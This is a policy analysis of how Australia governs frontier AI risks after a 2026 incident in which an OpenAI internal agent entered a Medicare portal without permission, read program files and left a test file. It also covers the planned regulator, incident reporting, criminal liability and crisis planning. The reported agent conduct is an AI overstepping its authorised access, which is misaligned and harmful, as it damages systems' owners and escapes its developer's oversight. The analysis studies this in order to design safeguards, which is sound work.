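The division between departments is a nearly circular explanation for the empty cells under "compel". Home Affairs has no power over developers because Parliament has not given it any, and moving the AI Safety Institute into Home Affairs would not change that. Cyber security has the same division, with technicians at ASD and policy staff at Home Affairs, and it works reasonably well for ordinary attacks, probably because the agencies have had a lot of practice.

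A lack of expertise was also not the main problem in the Medicare case. On 11 August 2026, ASD (2026) published advice that ambiguous instructions and poorly enforced boundaries could lead AI agents to take unsafe or unexpected actions. It warned organisations with online services that agents might find and exploit weaknesses "at speed and scale". By the following day, OpenAI's security team had a record of an agent doing much the same thing to Medicare. ASD had assessed the risk correctly but did not know that such an incident had already happened.

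The AI Safety Institute was working on related problems. According to *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* (Weatherall, 2026), it was studying with the Gradient Institute what happens when AI agents interact, and with CSIRO how to make AI systems follow their users' goals. This research should help the government understand the next incident, but it would not have revealed this one.

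Most frontier developers are also foreign, which may be the best structural explanation for Australia's lack of power over them. Australian officials have no right to enter a laboratory in San Francisco, for example. The problem is worse for open-weight models, because once people have downloaded copies, even the developer cannot recall them. In its rapid review, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet recommended encouraging AI companies to do research, training and safety work in Australia to "maximise leverage" with them, which suggests that the government does not yet have much.

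Still, Australia regulates foreign technology companies when it wants to. Since December 2025 its law has required social media platforms, most of them American, to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from having accounts, with fines of up to A$49.5 million. An AI company that sells subscriptions to Australians and wants to build data centres in Sydney also has reasons to obey Australian law. Distance also can't explain the gaps in work that officials would do within Australia. The government can decide for itself which official should call a developer in an emergency and who should investigate afterwards.

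### Rare events compete badly for money

Ministers have little to show for money spent preventing a disaster, but they can point to the result when they repair a failing computer system. For this reason, Cisco's *Securing the nation* recommends that the government change its budget process to fund cyber security according to risk, instead of favouring "incident-driven remediation, or visibly failing systems". Cisco sells security products, so it has an interest in more spending on prevention, but the pattern it describes is familiar.

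The "assess" column is probably weak more because of budgets than because of its gaps. Singapore, with less than a quarter of Australia's population, spends about A$11 million a year on its AI safety institute, according to Weatherall. Australia's institute gets an average of about $7.5 million a year. It has to assess three of the four risks largely alone or with one or two partners, and it may not have the staff to do so properly.

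Audit evidence suggests that preparation suffers in a similar way. The Australian National Audit Office found that, as of July 2024, agencies had not updated 32 per cent of publicly available crisis plans in the previous three years. The National Emergency Management Agency had focused its annual national exercises on natural disasters, and from 2022 it added complications such as mass power cuts. This focus is understandable in a country with frequent floods and bushfires, but it means that the agency that would lead the response to a novel AI crisis by default has mostly practised for other kinds of crisis.

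The government put space weather on the crisis list, with a lead agency and a national plan, because severe solar storms, though rare, could damage critical infrastructure. A shortage of money may explain why the AI Safety Institute tests fewer models than it should, but it is a poor excuse for not deciding who leads on AI risks or whom to notify, since naming a leader and writing a plan cost very little. Drafting a reporting law is also cheap compared with Australia's other security spending.

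### Gaps left on purpose or filled in secret

The industry department proposed a power over developers in September 2024, but the government then chose to rely on existing law. None of the explanations above accounts for that choice, which probably explains the "compel" column better than how departments divide their work.

The government had reason to be careful. Steven Kennedy, the head of PM&C, told a meeting of national leaders in August 2025 that the public service had tried to ban staff from using personal AI accounts for work but couldn't. So many people were already using them that nobody could enforce the rule, according to *We are walking and chewing gum at the same time* (Middleton, 2026). Having just abandoned that ban, the government might well hesitate to legislate for the companies that make chatbots. A premature law could also have relied on the wrong measure of danger, such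 as the computing power used in training, and needed amendment within a year.

The failed ban is only partly comparable to a duty to test the most capable AI models. Compliance with that duty would be easier to check, because only a few companies train those models, whereas it is hard to monitor what every public servant types into a phone.

Middleton describes a Labor Party divided over AI regulation, in which some people wanted minimal regulation and legal exemptions to attract AI companies, while others "were more inclined to put the whole thing in a box". By August 2026 Andrew Charlton was arguing that the country would get the benefits of AI only if the public trusted it to be safe, so the government would "succeed in both or succeed in neither". So the government was already moving away from its earlier position before it learned of the Medicare incident. After the incident, it announced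 plans for a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

Deciding to accept a risk requires some estimate of it, and agencies did not have to consider future harms in the 2025 mapping exercise. Ministers may have had better advice from the intelligence agencies. But the public record contains much stronger evidence that the government deliberately chose not to regulate developers than that it deliberately chose to have no specific plan for loss of control. In December 2025 the government had promised to look at how the crisis framework should treat AI, which suggests that it saw a problem there.

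Classified work could fill some of the other cells. The intelligence agencies may well have assessed which groups could use AI to make a biological weapon, and would have good reason not to publish their findings. The government also keeps some cyber work secret so that companies will cooperate. According to Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 28, 2024-25*, one of the 2024 cyber bills exempted documents relating to the National Cyber Security Coordinator from freedom of information law. Outsiders therefore can't easily check what the Coordinator has prepared.

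The Medicare incident is some evidence that Australia has no effective secret plan for rogue AI agents. PM&C's review found that the agencies' procedures did not suit novel incidents of this kind. If a secret plan existed, either the responsible officials did not know about it or it did not work. The incident is much weaker evidence about biological threats, where a classified plan could exist without any public event to test it.

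### What earlier coordinators could do

Australia has often dealt with problems that cross portfolios by appointing a coordinator. Clare O'Neil, then the home affairs minister, announced one for cyber security on 27 February 2023, months after hackers stole the personal data of millions of Optus and Medibank customers (Department of Home Affairs, *Interview with Sabra Lane, ABC AM*, 2023). She wanted the coordinator to give the government's work "some strategy and structure and spine" (iTnews, *Gov to set up national office for cyber security*). The job began in July with a very broad remit, covering national cyber policy, preparation for major incidents, responses to them and the government's own defences (Prime Minister of Australia, *Appointment of National Cyber Security Coordinator*).

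The Cyber Security Act 2024 then gave the Coordinator a legal role. Gilbert + Tobin's *Cyber security legislative package passes parliament* explains that the Coordinator leads the coordination and triage of significant incidents across government, and that affected organisations can volunteer information. The Coordinator has no power to compel anybody, although the Department of Home Affairs says the Coordinator "directs" the response. Only the home affairs minister and the head of the department can issue binding directions, under the SOCI Act.

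The Strategist's *Firebreaks for the digital age* (2025) defends this arrangement by arguing that victims are more open with an official who cannot punish them, as they are with ASD. The Act also bars other agencies from taking enforcement action using information that a victim volunteers to the Coordinator.

This argument is persuasive when the company is a victim, but less so when an AI developer's own agent caused the damage. Promising not to use the developer's account against it might produce a faster report, but could also protect the company whose conduct the government most needs to examine. It would probably be better for one body to receive the early warning and another to decide on penalties, provided the first can tell the second that an incident has occurred.

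The article also credits the Coordinator with saving time that agencies used to lose because lines of authority were unclear. In September 2026, however, agencies lost time before the Coordinator knew that coordination was needed.

The government created the National Counter Foreign Interference Coordinator in 2018, amid growing concern about covert Chinese influence in Australian politics. This official also sits in Home Affairs and coordinates policy and outreach, while ASIO and the police keep their powers to investigate. In 2018 Parliament also created new foreign interference offences and a public register of people who act for foreign governments. This gave other agencies new laws to enforce alongside the coordinator's work, whereas the officials coordinating AI policy in September 2026 had no equivalent law to rely on.

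The Critical Technologies Policy Coordination Office is an even closer precedent. The government set it up in PM&C in 2020 to coordinate advice on the security risks and economic value of technologies that included AI. It could advise but not regulate. After the 2022 election its work moved to the industry department. Albanese returned part of that work to PM&C four years later when he put an Office of AI there. An office that depends on a prime minister's interest is easier to move or dismantle when the prime minister changes than a regulator with its own Act.

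There is little good public evidence on whether such coordinators close gaps. The closest is the audit of the crisis framework, which is itself a system of coordinators. The Australian National Audit Office found that earlier versions had not defined roles clearly and that the 2024 revision was a substantial improvement. It advised agencies to test and exercise their plans so that everyone understands their role before a crisis. But the auditors did not examine how the framework performed in any real crisis, so they could show that the government's instructions had improved but not whether people followed them.

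Two commentaries from 2026 were sceptical of creating another coordinating body. Strategic Analysis Australia's *Australia's AI complacency* complained that Albanese had offered a new office "bringing coordination for everyone" while AI was already making it harder for ASD to protect Australian secrets. In *A harder target*, the newsletter writer geomastery argued that before choosing a minister or department to own the problem of AI and cyber security, the government should work out what that owner would need to be able to do, because ownership is "a set of capacities and authorities".

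A coordinator can settle which department drafts a policy and get the Australian Signals Directorate and the AI Safety Institute to share what they know. When an incident occurs, the coordinator can make sure the right people know and arrange an investigation. But if none of the departments has power over a developer, coordinating them does not give them that power.

### Where Britain puts the work

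Britain also divides AI security among several bodies. It put its AI Security Institute in the technology department that Burnham later abolished, as Australia put its institute in the industry department. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency, just as Australia's cyber centre is part of the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD).

The larger difference is that the British institute has a much bigger budget, so it can test models itself and offer developers expertise they may want. This gives developers a reason to provide early access. Australia's institute has to rely more on goodwill and on what its partners share.

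Britain has also strengthened central control over government cyber security. The UK Government's *Government Cyber Action Plan* admits that ministers inherited ageing systems that modern security measures often cannot defend, and blames years of underinvestment. It gives a new Government Cyber Unit more than £210 million to support departments and demand "measurable progress" from them. The technology department said this would include clear minimum standards and more practical help during incidents, according to Civil Service World's *New cross-government cyber unit announced*. Australian departments also have binding minimum standards, but they largely assess their own compliance.

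A unit like this might have found the weakness in the Medicare portal before OpenAI's agent did, but it would have had no more authority over OpenAI than ASD had, because its job is to improve government systems. Britain's AI Security Institute also depends on developers' consent to test their unreleased models, and Britain has not passed a general AI Act. Copying the British arrangements would strengthen Australia's assessments and defences but add little to its powers to compel developers.

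## July to December 2026: an Office of AI, a planned regulator and the other proposed reforms

Copying Britain's arrangements would give Australia little power over AI developers. In the second half of 2026, the Australian government began designing its own powers over them. It set up an Office of AI in July and announced a safety regulator in November. By early December the office was operating, but the regulator was still only planned, because creating it requires an Act of Parliament and the government had not introduced a bill.

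### The Office of AI and the standards it is drafting

Albanese announced the Office of AI in a speech at the University of Sydney on 15 July 2026, ten weeks before Australians heard about the Medicare incident. The office opened the same day inside PM&C, the prime minister's department. According to PM&C's *Office of AI*, it coordinates federal agencies to "design and legislate" AI standards and to "unlock AI training in Australia". The department names the industry minister, his assistant minister for technology and the industry department as close partners. It names no security minister or agency and gives no staff numbers, budget or legal powers.

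The office has the prime minister's backing, which could help a great deal if the industry and home affairs ministers disagree about a draft law.

The standards announced in July were mostly about data centres and copyright. In Anthony Albanese's *AI in Australia's interests* (2026), the government said that large data centres would be legally required to underwrite their own new power supply and pay their full share of connection costs. It also promised rules on water use. Scimex, a science news service, reported that Albanese had ruled out a copyright waiver for AI companies. *Prime Minister announces national AI regulation*, a briefing by the law firm Gadens, described a move from sector-by-sector responses to a single "clear, consistent and mandatory" framework that would not try to cover every eventuality. Sinha and Maguire's *Australian PM announces national AI framework, legislation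 expected in 2027* (2026) reported that the government planned to introduce the legislation in early 2027.

Five days after the speech, a group of ministers published a separate list of AI safety priorities. Henry Fraser, of the Queensland University of Technology's law school, welcomed the renewed energy and described the list, which included a duty of care for digital services, privacy reform, safety at work, surveillance pricing (using personal data to decide what each customer pays) and rules for automated decisions by government. These are worthwhile subjects, but none of them would help much if somebody used a model to attack a power grid. In July, Albanese did give national security as one reason for a more interventionist approach, according to So (2026), in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*. However, the government had not yet turned that concern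 into duties for developers.

The office's two main jobs are also in tension, because its staff have to persuade AI companies to train models in Australia while writing the rules those companies will have to follow. Combining the jobs may produce more workable rules, and it spares ministers from having to negotiate with each other. It could also tempt officials to soften a safety duty that a large investor dislikes. The government now plans to give enforcement to a separate regulator, which should reduce that temptation once the rules are in force, but not while the office is drafting them.

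Parliament began its own examination on 20 August, when it appointed the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. The committee's terms of reference include national security and cyber security. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) lists both among the areas of law identified for possible reform, along with copyright, data sovereignty, consumer protection and deepfakes. The committee has already been useful on security, because its October hearing put OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts of their rogue agents on the public record. No reporting date has come to light. If the committee reports before the government finishes its bill, it can influence the bill's design, but afterwards it can mostly suggest amendments.

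### What the government accepted when it accepted 18 recommendations

On 10 November the government accepted every recommendation of the rapid review into the Medicare incident, but several of them commit it only to considering a proposal. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which led the review, grouped its proposed improvements under four aims: safer development of AI, better collaboration with AI companies, readiness for AI-related crises and stronger government cyber security. The table lists the reporting and criminal law proposals separately because they would affect companies most.

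| Purpose | What PM&C wants | Operative words | Effect on AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation with developers | More exchange of information, technical work and staff; more AI research and training in Australia | "strengthen", "explore", "continue to encourage" | Voluntary |
| Reporting | Reports of AI safety incidents within a set time; protection for those who disclose them | "consider", "explore options" | None until Parliament passes a law |
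| Criminal law | Penalties for the worst breaches of regulation, a new offence, or both | "consider options" | None until Parliament passes a law |
| Crisis response | Faster sharing of information among agencies; revised plans | "should be strengthened", "need to reassess" | None directly |
| Government cyber security | Less old technology, fewer systems exposed to the internet, more AI in defence | "should", "reinforces the need" | None directly |

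The review's cautious verbs are defensible, since officials had less than seven weeks and little time to consult anyone or draft a workable offence. They also let ministers study an idea and then drop it while still honouring the recommendation. On the day he accepted the review, however, Albanese promised compulsory reporting, which it had only recommended he consider.

Cooperation is the easiest aim to pursue straight away. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet wants officials to engage with OpenAI's new Australian taskforce and to explore secondments, staff exchanges and technical placements with frontier companies. An official who had spent six months at one of these companies would know whom to call in an emergency and what to ask, which Services Australia plainly did not know in September. Officials who hope for a job at an AI company may go easy on it, but ordinary conflict-of-interest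 rules could manage most of that risk, provided seconded staff do not also decide on penalties. The recommendation is addressed to the government as a whole, so someone still has to choose a body to run the exchanges. The AI Safety Institute seems the natural choice.

### Compulsory reporting and protection for people who disclose

The review's wording on reporting is broad. It asks the government to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" covering, among other things, misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) describes misaligned behaviour as conduct that conflicts with the developer's intentions.

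Taken literally, that definition could produce more reports than the recipient can handle. Developers test their models partly to provoke bad behaviour, and a large laboratory may see some every day. A narrower rule could require a report whenever an AI system, without permission, enters or changes a computer system outside the developer's control. That would have covered the Medicare entry while excluding nearly everything that happens inside a test environment. It would not cover a model found in testing to be very good at designing pathogens, so the law would probably need a separate trigger for dangerous capabilities.

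When the deadline starts matters as much as its length. Under a three-day deadline that started when OpenAI's security team recorded the Medicare entry, Services Australia would have heard 26 days earlier than it did. The same deadline, counted from the end of the company's investigation, might have made no difference.

A badly designed reporting duty could also make companies less careful. OpenAI found the Medicare entry because it searched billions of old records. If the law punishes companies only for failing to report what they know, they have a reason not to search. Parliament could deal with this by requiring developers to monitor agents that have internet access, or by counting the deadline from when a reasonably careful company would have noticed the incident. Both are harder to enforce than a simple deadline, because a regulator has to decide how much monitoring is enough.

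To encourage candour, the review recommends that the government explore protections for disclosures by AI developers "and others", including disclosures of near misses, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The protections would be modelled on the "limited use" rule that already covers what victims tell the National Cyber Security Coordinator.

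Such protection looks most valuable for near misses. If an engineer at an AI developer sees an agent try and fail to get into a water utility's network, the attempt has done no damage and the utility may not know about it. The developer's lawyers will probably see little benefit in telling a government that might use the report against the company. If protection persuaded the company to report the attempt, officials could warn the utility and ask other developers whether their agents had done the same.

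Protecting a company whose agent has already done damage is harder to justify. Parliament could bar prosecutors from using the company's report as evidence but let them build a case from other records. The company would then have less reason to delay its first warning, but reporting would not give it immunity. If the word "others" covers employees and outside researchers, the government would also have a source of information when a company decides to say nothing.

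Neither recommendation specifies which body would receive the reports. ASD can act on technical details fastest, the Coordinator can alert the rest of government, the AI Safety Institute can judge what an incident reveals about a model, and the planned regulator will want to know whether anyone broke the rules. A single reporting point that automatically passed each report to all four would avoid the delay seen in September, when news took days to travel between portfolios. It would also help address a common complaint among infrastructure operators that they already send similar reports to several agencies.

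### A "failure to prevent" offence

The review also asks the Attorney-General's Department to work with the federal police, Home Affairs and others on options for changing the criminal law. The government could apply criminal penalties to "egregious regulatory non-compliance", create a new offence, or do both. The offence would apply to a company that develops a model which engages in harmful conduct, if the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm".

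Penalties for non-compliance would require regulations to be in place, but they could apply before anyone is hurt, for instance if a company hides a dangerous test result. The "failure to prevent" offence would apply only after a model has done something harmful, so it is a weaker tool against catastrophic risks, although the threat of prosecution may still change how companies behave beforehand.

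Its main advantage is that prosecutors would not have to show that anyone intended the harm, as they generally would for serious hacking. Information Age reported that Tony Burke, the minister for home affairs and cyber security, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Australia has had a comparable offence since 2024 for companies that fail to stop their staff and agents from bribing foreign officials.

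If the proposed laws applied to the Medicare incident, a court would have to decide whether reading program files and leaving a small test file on a server was "harmful conduct". If it was, prosecutors could point out that the model lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public products and that the company took up to 54 days to notice the entry. OpenAI could reply that few people in the industry had expected an agent to behave that way. According to Bot Mutiny, Albanese did not directly answer when reporters asked whether the June incident would have broken the proposed laws. Bot Mutiny also relayed a Guardian report that OpenAI would not face criminal penalties.

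What counts as a reasonable step will also change as quickly as the technology. Courts might look to the safety frameworks that companies publish, since a company that broke its own rules would struggle to claim it had been careful. But this would give companies a reason to write vaguer frameworks.

Open-weight models make it hard even to identify the defendant. If a criminal downloads a model, removes its safeguards and deploys it, both the original company and the criminal have arguably developed the version that did the harm. Holding the original company liable for every later change could end open publication of capable models, which some people would welcome but many researchers would oppose. Exempting it completely would leave a large gap in the law. A sensible middle course might be to consider whether, before publishing the model, the company tested how easily others could remove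 the safeguards.

The offence is also hard to reconcile with the proposed protection for disclosures, because a company that reports an incident may be giving prosecutors the basis for a case against it. The government has asked officials to work on both ideas, and it would be a mistake for separate teams to finish them without coordinating.

### Changes to crisis arrangements

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet proposed two changes to the government's own procedures, faster information-sharing and revised crisis plans. Neither needs a new law, so they could take effect first.

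A general promise to share information is weaker than a standing list of events that always require a call to the Coordinator. Reassessing plans one agency at a time is a more serious weakness, because each agency might assume that the rest of government was working normally. The health department would consider engineered diseases and the energy agencies would consider power failures, but a single AI model could contribute to both at once. Somebody has to examine that combination, and PM&C is the obvious candidate because it maintains the crisis framework. The reassessment also needs a deadline, because auditors found many crisis plans out of date in 2024.

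The proposals still don't make clear who would deal with the developer during an AI crisis. The government could amend the crisis framework to give that job to the AI Safety Institute or the new regulator, without waiting for the bill.

Some ministers have been more confident in the existing arrangements than the review justifies. On the day the government released the recommendations, Defence minister Richard Marles said the review showed Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections in place right now". His statement leaves out PM&C's main criticism, that the procedures did not suit this kind of incident.

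### The regulator and its six obligations

The regulator would enforce standards on all frontier AI companies operating in Australia, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). The companies would have to:

1. maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment
2. identify and manage serious risks from their models
3. notify the government of incidents rapidly
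4. allow independent assessment of their models
5. publish safety and security frameworks and keep them up to date
6. respond to new standards and rules as the technology changes.

Several of these resemble the guardrails that the industry department proposed in 2024 and the government later set aside. The new list is narrower because it would apply only to developers of the most advanced models, not to the ordinary businesses that the Productivity Commission was worried about. It is also stronger in some ways. The 2024 plan relied mainly on companies testing their own models, while the new one would let outsiders examine them. But the list has no equivalent of the earlier proposal that companies disclose when they train a large and potentially dangerous model. Without such disclosure, the government might not learn of a new model until it is nearly finished.

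The obligation on security controls covers development as well as deployment. This matters because the agent in the Medicare portal was an internal model, which a law limited to products on sale would not have covered. The law would also have to cover a company's conduct wherever it took place, because the June incident had nothing to do with OpenAI's sales of services to Australians. The regulator could act if "operating in Australia" describes which companies the law covers, but a research run in California might fall outside the law if the phrase merely describes which activities it covers.

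The definition of "frontier" could also cause problems. ABC News reports that government documents define frontier models as the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current capability. A model that can help someone attack a bank could therefore fall outside the category a year later, when newer models have overtaken it, even though it is just as dangerous. The law could avoid this by keeping a model on the list until tests show that its risks are low, or by defining the category partly by what a model can do.

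None of the six obligations expressly lets an Australian official order a company to suspend a model or shut down an agent that is causing harm, so this more basic power seems to be missing. A company that ignored a dangerous agent might later pay a large penalty for poor risk management, but that would not stop the agent while it was causing harm. Earlier in 2026 Good Ancestors argued for incident reporting that would support ministerial powers of direction. This combination makes sense because a report is more useful to a minister who can act on it. However, a minister who rashly switched off a widely used model could do great harm, since hospitals and businesses may depend on it. A short time limit on such orders and quick review by a court would reduce that danger.

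### Whether the penalties can work

Albanese promised "significant penalties" without giving a figure. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, thinks the approach is too weak. According to Guardian reporting cited by Bot Mutiny, he said it was "almost impossible to fine them enough" and called for the people who run AI companies to be criminally liable. The offence the review describes applies to companies, so it would meet his demand only if the government extended it to executives.

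He has a point about fixed fines. The A$49.5 million maximum under the social media age limit would pay for only about two months of OpenAI's search of its records for other incidents. A fine set as a share of worldwide revenue would grow with the company. Criminal liability might give executives an even stronger incentive to comply, but Australia would need to arrest them within its jurisdiction or persuade another country to extradite them. It might also make executives more reluctant to put safety concerns in writing.

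The regulator would have the most influence over companies that want Australian customers, government contracts or data centres. A developer with none of these could ignore it. An American company could also leave the Australian market, and the government would then have to decide whether to make concessions to keep a popular product.

According to So, Anna-Maria Arabia, chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, told the *Australian Financial Review* that the regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the frontier AI supply chain. She wanted the country to "attract training compute" and saw its copyright licensing arrangements as the main barrier. Such investment would help, because a company with a large data centre in Sydney has assets that an Australian court can reach. PM&C recommended encouraging it for much the same reason. But "only" is too strong, because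 a company that sells to Australians already has something to lose. Investment can also weaken a regulator, since a government that has spent years trying to attract a company may be slow to punish it.

The dispute over copyright could delay the safety provisions, including the duty to report a rogue agent, because the government plans to put them in the same legislation as the rules on energy and copyright. Creators, power companies and technology investors all have a great deal at stake in those rules. A single bill could attract broad support. If an argument over an issue such as songwriters' royalties held it up, ministers could split the bill.

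The government presents the framework as a way to build trust and attract investment, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). OpenAI said it would work with the government on the legislation. Its help is useful because the company knows what its systems can record and how quickly. Officials will also need other sources of technical advice, since OpenAI has an interest in where the thresholds are set.

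The European Union already has a reporting duty, so Australia is a "first mover", as Albanese called it, only in a limited sense. The European duty should make the Australian law cheaper to comply with, provided the forms and definitions are similar enough for a company to submit nearly the same report under both.

### Who would do what

The AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent assessments, Information Age reports. Companies would have to give it access to their models, which would solve one of its main problems. But it would have to check the world's most advanced models on about $7.5 million a year. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, wants the government to set skill requirements for people who test high-risk models and investigate incidents. "Where are those people in the plan?" its chief executive asked. The society's members would benefit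 from such requirements, but the concern is valid, because a legal right to inspect a model achieves little if the inspectors lack the skills to assess it.

The November announcements did not settle whether the regulator would handle national security risks itself or leave them to existing agencies. The duties to manage serious risks and keep models secure would naturally cover cyber attacks, weapons and loss of control. But earlier Australian rules on AI have repeatedly exempted the defence and intelligence agencies or treated their work separately. An exemption for a secret military use may be reasonable, but it should not excuse the company that built the underlying model from those duties, because the company would probably sell a similar version to the public.

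The division of work with Home Affairs and ASD is equally unclear. If a hospital asks ASD for help and technicians find that an AI agent caused the breach, ASD's promise of confidentiality to victims might prevent it from telling the AI regulator what happened. Parliament could let ASD tell the regulator who developed the agent without naming the hospital, so that an investigation could begin.

Home Affairs could use the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act to order a power company to disconnect an AI system while the regulator was telling the developer to preserve the same system as evidence. Each order might be sensible on its own, but they could conflict, so the law needs to specify which takes priority. Stopping the damage should usually come before investigating it.

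A stronger regulator would also give the state more knowledge and power, which carries some risks specific to AI. Assessors may learn about software flaws before they are fixed, and an intelligence agency could use those flaws in its own operations. ASD both defends Australian networks and conducts cyber operations abroad, so developers might hesitate to share their findings if all of them went to ASD. A rule that officials may use assessment results only to protect people and enforce the law would make cooperation easier. The Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security could check that ASD followed it.

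### What is law and what is still a plan

Parliament has not yet passed a law that places special safety duties on AI developers. The table shows how far each measure had got by early December 2026.

| Measure | Status | What has to happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Office of AI | At work since 15 July | It drafts the standards; it has no Act of its own |
| AI Standards | The government has decided to legislate | A bill, which the government plans for 2027 |
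| Safety regulator | The prime minister has announced it | Parliament has to create it and set its penalties |
| Six obligations on developers | The government has published an outline | Ministers have to settle definitions, thresholds and deadlines |
| Protection for disclosures | The government has agreed to explore options | A decision, then probably an Act |
| New criminal penalties or offences | The government has agreed to consider options | A decision, then an Act |
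| Changes to crisis procedures | The government has accepted them | Agencies have to revise their plans and practise them |

News reports have not always distinguished these stages. In November, So wrote that the government "has established" the regulator, when it had only said that it would. The Guardian, as relayed by Bot Mutiny, reported that the government would consider the six obligations, while other outlets reported that the standards would require them. The more cautious description is safer until a bill is available. Mandatory reporting is still under consideration. The day after Albanese disclosed the Medicare incident, The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reported that new laws in 2027 might include it.

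### Proposals from outside government

Good Ancestors had asked for some of these reforms well before the Medicare incident. In its submission on the 2024 cyber security bills, it called for an AI safety institute, which Australia now has, and a national risk assessment covering all hazards and future risks from AI. It also wanted the government to use its existing risk management powers against national security threats from AI. This would be quicker than waiting for a new Act but would apply mostly to infrastructure operators.

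A national risk assessment would assign someone to compare AI threats with each other and with more familiar dangers. PM&C or Home Affairs could run it, with a named department responsible for each risk, as in Britain. It would cover the future harms that the 2025 mapping exercise left out and identify shared causes that a plan-by-plan review could miss. Critics could reasonably object that estimates for events with no history will look more precise than they are, and that the intelligence behind them will have to stay secret. Officials could publish ranges and keep the evidence classified. An assessment would not give any agency new powers, but it would require ministers to consider a risk before deciding to accept it.

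The case for a larger AI Safety Institute has strengthened since November, because the government now wants the institute to carry out assessments that companies cannot refuse. Supporters have suggested funding of up to $100 million a year. The institute would find it hard to spend that much well at once, since it competes with AI companies for the same few specialists. Parliament could make developers pay for their own assessments, which would spare taxpayers and let the institute grow with its workload. Parliament would then have to prevent companies from choosing their assessor or bargaining over the fee. Even with more money, the institute might not be able to stay independent inside the department that promotes the industry.

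The charity's 2024 position on developers' duties looks close to what the government now proposes. In *Mandatory Guardrails*, it supported meaningful obligations on the makers of frontier systems but warned that one set of rules for every model, developer and user would regulate some too heavily and others too lightly. The November plan avoids overregulating smaller developers by covering only frontier companies, but it could still leave them, and people who modify open-weight models, too lightly regulated. The charity also thought Australia should be "courageous" and try to shape rules abroad, though a country with a small AI industry will probably have more influence by joining others' rules than by inventing its own.

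Diplomacy matters most where Australian law cannot reach. The United States can give orders to the companies that build most of the leading models, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026. The Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade could seek an agreement under which American officials would pass on reports of incidents affecting Australia and help find the right person at a company in an emergency. Such an agreement would depend on the goodwill of the administration in office. The Straits Times reported that the Medicare incident had already brought more scrutiny to technology relations between the two countries, and large fines on American companies could strain them further.

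China is harder to influence. Its companies publish capable open-weight models, which Australians can download even if the developer has never done business in Australia. Good Ancestors recommended that the government invite Australian AI safety scientists to join international dialogues, including with China. Scientists can compare ways of testing models for dangerous abilities without revealing secrets, but they would need clear advice on what not to discuss, because the test results could also help an attacker. These talks will not compel anyone to act, but they could produce a Chinese contact who would respond if a model escaped human control, which no Australian regulator could arrange by law.
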